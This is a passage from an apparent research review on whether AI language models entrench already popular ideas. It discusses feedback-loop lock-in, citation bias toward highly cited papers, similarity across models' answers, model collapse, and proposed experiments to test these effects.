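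Researchers would need to repeat this comparison across several models, since one launch could coincide with other events. They should also count new projects that list a tool as a dependency, because automatic updates inflate download figures. The effect should be smaller among people whose agents look up current documentation, and that difference would help distinguish the effect from ordinary growth.

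System prompts could provide a similar test of Kinlan's loop through toolmakers. The website vale.rocks proposes comparing past system prompts with trends in package downloads, but says the data would probably be noisy. A company could run a cleaner test by leaving React out of the system prompt for a random group of its users, then comparing what they and other users build and which tools each group chooses for its next project.

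## Whether AI models entrench ideas that are already popular

A popular idea has fewer built-in advantages than a popular software library. Programmers benefit when other people use the same library, because those people write add-ons, answer questions and fix bugs. Someone who accepts an unpopular theory of how birds navigate doesn't need anyone else to accept it. People can also hold several ideas at once, so a historian who learns a new explanation for a war can keep the old one in mind. Changing one's mind usually takes less work than rewriting a program, although it can be hard for a scientist who has built a career on one theory.

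Arthur's form of lock-in therefore applies mainly to ideas that people need to share, such as units of measurement and technical terms. The effect of visibility applies more widely, since it appeared in the music experiment, where popularity didn't make a song more useful. The training loop for tools could also apply to ideas if people repeat in their own writing what models mention most often, though compatibility usually wouldn't strengthen it.

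Popularity is also harder to measure for ideas than for software packages. Package registries count downloads, but there is no similar record of how many people believe an idea. Researchers use substitutes such as citations, which can mislead because authors also cite papers they disagree with.

### People and models learning from each other

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how people and an AI model could make each other confident in a wrong answer. In the paper's mathematical model, a group of people tries to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making observations, which contain random errors but are right on average. Everyone reports their current estimate and their confidence in it to an AI. The AI combines these reports and sends the result back, and each person combines it with their own observations.

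The problem is that people treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, when it partly consists of their own earlier opinions. They count those opinions twice, become more confident, and report the higher confidence to the AI. Suppose there are N − 1 people, the AI gives each person's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ₂. One trip around the loop multiplies the confidence that comes from old opinions by

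(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, the product of the three numbers is 0.25, so the echo of old opinions fades and everyone approaches the truth. With both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, and confidence in old opinions grows exponentially. New observations add confidence only at a steady rate, so the earliest opinions outweigh everything learned later.

Qiu and colleagues prove that above a value of 1, the group never settles on the true number. The group may still end up close to it, because people's errors are independent in this model and the early errors of 100 people would mostly cancel out. A misconception that most people shared at the start would be more serious, since later evidence would hardly shift it. Qiu and colleagues also note that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows, which would make the threshold harder to reach.

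An idea's popularity in the training data plays only a small role here. The AI doesn't exaggerate the majority view, and the double counting would cause lock-in even if the AI reported everyone's opinions in exactly the right proportions.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all played by GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for young people. In each round they consulted an "authority", an instance of the same model that had read all their opinions. On every topic, the agents' opinions ended up clustered near one end of the scale.

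Repeated averaging could explain why the agents came to agree, but not why they moved to an extreme. On one topic, the average opinion rose from near the middle of the scale to around 0.9 out of 1. GPT-4.1 Nano's leanings may have caused that shift. The agents also received no new evidence and were told how far to trust the authority, so the simulation is weak evidence of how quickly real people would converge.

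### The evidence from ChatGPT conversations

For real-world evidence, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how varied they were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On these subjects, messages to GPT-4 became less varied over time, while messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo became more varied.

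They then tested whether the trend turned downwards when the website switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, it did after all three updates they could study. The results were less consistent on other measures. For the second GPT-3.5 Turbo update, four of the six measures showed no statistically significant change. A separate analysis of the most active 1% of users found declines on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant, and neither was on the main measure.

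A message to a chatbot is also a poor guide to what its writer believes. If a new version refused more political requests, for example, people might stop making them without changing their politics. New versions also differ in ability, which could change what people use them for. Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are unsure why the drops occurred. They did not test whether the concepts that survived were the ones most common in the training data. The usage data are therefore compatible with a feedback loop, but they don't establish one or show that popular ideas benefited.

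### Which papers models cite

Citations provide better evidence about popularity because databases record each paper's citation count. Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, gave GPT-4o the titles, abstracts and publication details of 10,000 papers. They asked it to suggest, without a search tool, as many references as each paper had. Of nearly 275,000 suggestions, about 43% matched a real publication. Around 90% of these were among the 10% most cited works in their field and year, and more than 60% were in the top 1%, over twice the proportion among the papers' own references.

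Some of this gap could come from discarding the invented references, since a model is more likely to get the details of a famous paper right. To check, Algaba and colleagues compared GPT-4o's real references with an equal number of the most cited references from each paper's own list. GPT-4o's were still more highly cited. They were also about as relevant to the paper's topic as the human choices, so the model was not listing famous papers regardless of topic.

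Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, found a similar preference in newer models, including GPT-5.1. They took 1,746 papers from language-processing conferences in 2025, removed each sentence that contained a citation, and had six models write a replacement with the same number of references. The models chose papers 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited as the ones people had chosen for the same kind of citation (3.6 times for GPT-5.1).

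The gap was much smaller when the sentence contrasted a paper with the author's own work or disagreed with it. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-72B chose less-cited papers than people did there. Models also contrasted or disagreed less often, in 11 to 17% of their citations compared with 19% for people. When the original sentence was critical, the model's replacement was supportive in 12.5 to 31.1% of cases, depending on the model, while the opposite change happened in only 3.6 to 7.6%. This could help established ideas even if a model cited the right papers, because readers would see fewer objections to those ideas.

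Some evidence suggests that how often ideas appear in the training text contributes to AI models entrenching popular ones. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for 100 references on 20 computing topics. For references that matched real papers, the accuracy of the details rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (correlation of 0.75). Above about 1,200 citations, the model reproduced the details almost word for word. Niimi used citation counts as a stand-in for how often a paper appears in the training text, which could not be measured directly.

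However, remembering a paper is different from choosing to recommend it. A human expert asked to name five papers on a topic would probably pick well-known ones too, and many papers are highly cited because they are useful. A general preference for familiar papers also doesn't explain why the bias was much weaker in critical sentences. Liu and colleagues suggest that highly cited papers may appear more often in positive passages in the training text. If so, the models learned which papers are common in each kind of passage, as we would expect from the pretraining objective. Nobody has tested this by changing how often a paper appears in the training data.

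### Similar answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that models converge on the same ideas, which would limit the range of ideas people encounter even if they use different models. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. Software then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum.

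Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success. In the best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and most answers compared it to a river or a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that these scores exaggerate the similarity. The original study compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to be low. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in their revised paper that this is only a rough reference point. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The table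 shows how many pairs of answers scored above two thresholds.

| Pairs of answers to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, as judged by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, as grouped by software | 61% | 32% |

Two answers can therefore score high just because they address the same topic in the same style. But the original pairs still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some of the similarity is in the ideas themselves.

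When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the time example with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river, compared with 90.2% of answers from 43 of the original models. Weaving, the supposed second cluster, appeared in only 3.3% of those older answers. The models did favour one idea heavily, but time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

The metaphor's popularity in training data is a natural explanation, because people have compared time to a river since ancient Greece. But models could be copying human habits accurately or exaggerating them. If 80% of human writers would also choose a river, the models match human habits, but if only half would, the models exaggerate the preference, perhaps partly because of typicality bias in post-training. Neither study has a human comparison group. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but gave up because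 they suspected that AI had written most of them.

Jiang and colleagues say the causes are unclear, and suggest that developers may use similar data or train on text from other companies' models. Either practice could make models agree on an idea that is not especially common in human writing.

Instructions also affect the preference. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, asking for unusual metaphors reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of different ideas did not change significantly. A user who asks for something unusual can therefore get the most common idea less often, but may not get a much wider range of ideas.

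### Narrower research topics

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, studied 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a classifier to identify papers that used AI methods, then represented each paper as a point, with papers on similar subjects close together. Batches of AI papers spanned a 4.63% narrower range than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that researchers were working on similar problems without building on each other's results.

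Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. This gives individual scientists a reason to adopt AI even if it narrows their field. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. AI papers also made up only 0.75% of the total, and the 4.63% figure compares them with other papers, so it does not measure how much science as a whole has narrowed.

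This study provides little evidence about language models. Most of the papers used older methods, such as programs that classify images or find patterns in measurements, which have no text corpus in which an idea could be popular. Hao and colleagues also examined why scientists applied AI to some topics more than others. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding made almost no difference, while the amount of available data seemed to matter a great deal. Their results for the period since ChatGPT's release are similar but preliminary.

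An AI system that supplies missing data should draw researchers to topics they had avoided for lack of it. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found evidence of this after the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures. Early drug development had not yet shown a similar shift. AlphaFold is not a language model, but its release clearly drew attention to neglected subjects.

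### Model collapse

Model collapse is the most directly connected to rarity among these mechanisms. Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2024. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes their setup, in which each new model trains on text produced by earlier models and information about the original text gradually disappears.

Rare ideas disappear first because a random sample can easily miss them. Suppose each model trains only on 1,000 passages written by the previous one. If an idea has a 1% chance of appearing in each passage, the chance that all 1,000 leave it out is about 1 in 23,000. If it has a 0.1% chance of appearing, the chance that all 1,000 leave it out is about 37%. Once the idea is missing from the training text, the next model cannot learn it.

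Common ideas can disappear too, though it takes longer. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) compares the process to a random walk, like A's changing lead in Arthur's model. In a simple version with several competing answers, random changes continue until only one remains, and each answer's chance of surviving equals its original share. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) uses the term "total collapse" for the final state, when the model always produces the same token.

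These results depend on discarding the original text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) confirmed that models deteriorate when synthetic data replace the real data in each round, but found no collapse in experiments that kept the original data and added each new batch to them. Keeping the old data limits drift. In the earlier example, if each model adds 1,000 passages to the collection instead of replacing it, an idea with a 1% share will typically drift by only about a quarter of a percentage point, however many rounds follow.

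That calculation assumes that each model reproduces the proportions of its training text. If models sharpen those proportions, with g = 2 in the earlier formula, an idea with a 1% share of the text appears in only about 0.01% of the new passages. Keeping the original text stops the idea from vanishing, but its share falls to about 0.1% after nine rounds as conventional passages accumulate. This is only an illustration, but it fits the finding in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* that biased estimation speeds up collapse.

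Later work also suggests that keeping old data may not be enough to prevent collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and suggests that each round may need fresh real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a sufficiently high proportion of real data is critical for stability.

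Developers can easily keep old text, so they can avoid the extreme version of model collapse. Finding new text that people wrote without AI is harder, as the failed attempt to collect human metaphors suggests. There is still little direct evidence that collapse has removed any particular idea from a commercial model.

### Whether models also spread unfamiliar ideas

The best evidence against entrenchment comes from scientists' use of language models. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million preprints and 246 million online visits to scientific documents. Scientists who used language models to draft papers read and cited a wider range of earlier work, including more books and more recent, less-cited documents. The researchers counted only citations they could confirm as real, according to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists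 to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), so invented references do not explain the difference. It could still partly reflect which scientists choose to use AI.

This seems to contradict the citation experiments, but those tested models on their own. A scientist can ignore the famous papers in a model's answer, ask for less obvious ones, or use a search tool. Saving time on writing might also leave scientists more time to read. Kusumegi and colleagues' results are therefore a better guide to what has happened so far, while the experiments show what could happen if scientists let a model choose their references.

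Models might also introduce people to work from outside their own circle. Liu and colleagues mapped the network of who had written papers with whom. Human authors cited themselves or a direct collaborator in 7 to 10% of cases, compared with 0.5 to 1.6% for the models. The models' choices were also slightly more distant in the network, at 3.65 to 3.89 steps on average, compared with 3.40 for people. These figures cover only the citations that Liu and colleagues could place in the network, which were a quarter or less of the total.

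As with software libraries, a model can show each person more variety and still entrench ideas that are already popular. If it recommends the same famous paper to everyone, the paper may be new to each of them, but the field's citations become more concentrated.

A randomised trial could measure both how varied each scientist's citations are and how concentrated citations are overall. Researchers would assign some scientists to search the literature with a language model and others with an ordinary search engine, then compare the papers they cited. If models mainly broaden reading, the scientists using them should cite more papers that are new to them, and together they should cite a larger number of different papers. If models entrench popular work, a greater share of that group's citations should go to the most cited 1% of papers, even if individuals discover papers they had not known.

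To test whether popularity in the training data is the cause, researchers would have to change that data. They could choose pairs of equally relevant, little-known papers, add many passages about one paper from each pair to an open model's training data, and measure how much more often the model recommended that paper. They could then give the original and altered models to different groups of scientists to see whether the recommendations changed what the scientists cited.

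The full loop is harder to test because it runs through several generations of models. Qiu and colleagues point out that AI companies could run randomised experiments on their own chatbots, and that outside researchers could use a browser extension to alter the replies people see. A company could also train two versions of a model that differ only in whether they learn from recent conversations with users. If the loop narrows opinion, people who use the version that learns from those conversations should become more alike over time, both in what they ask and in the beliefs they report in separate surveys.
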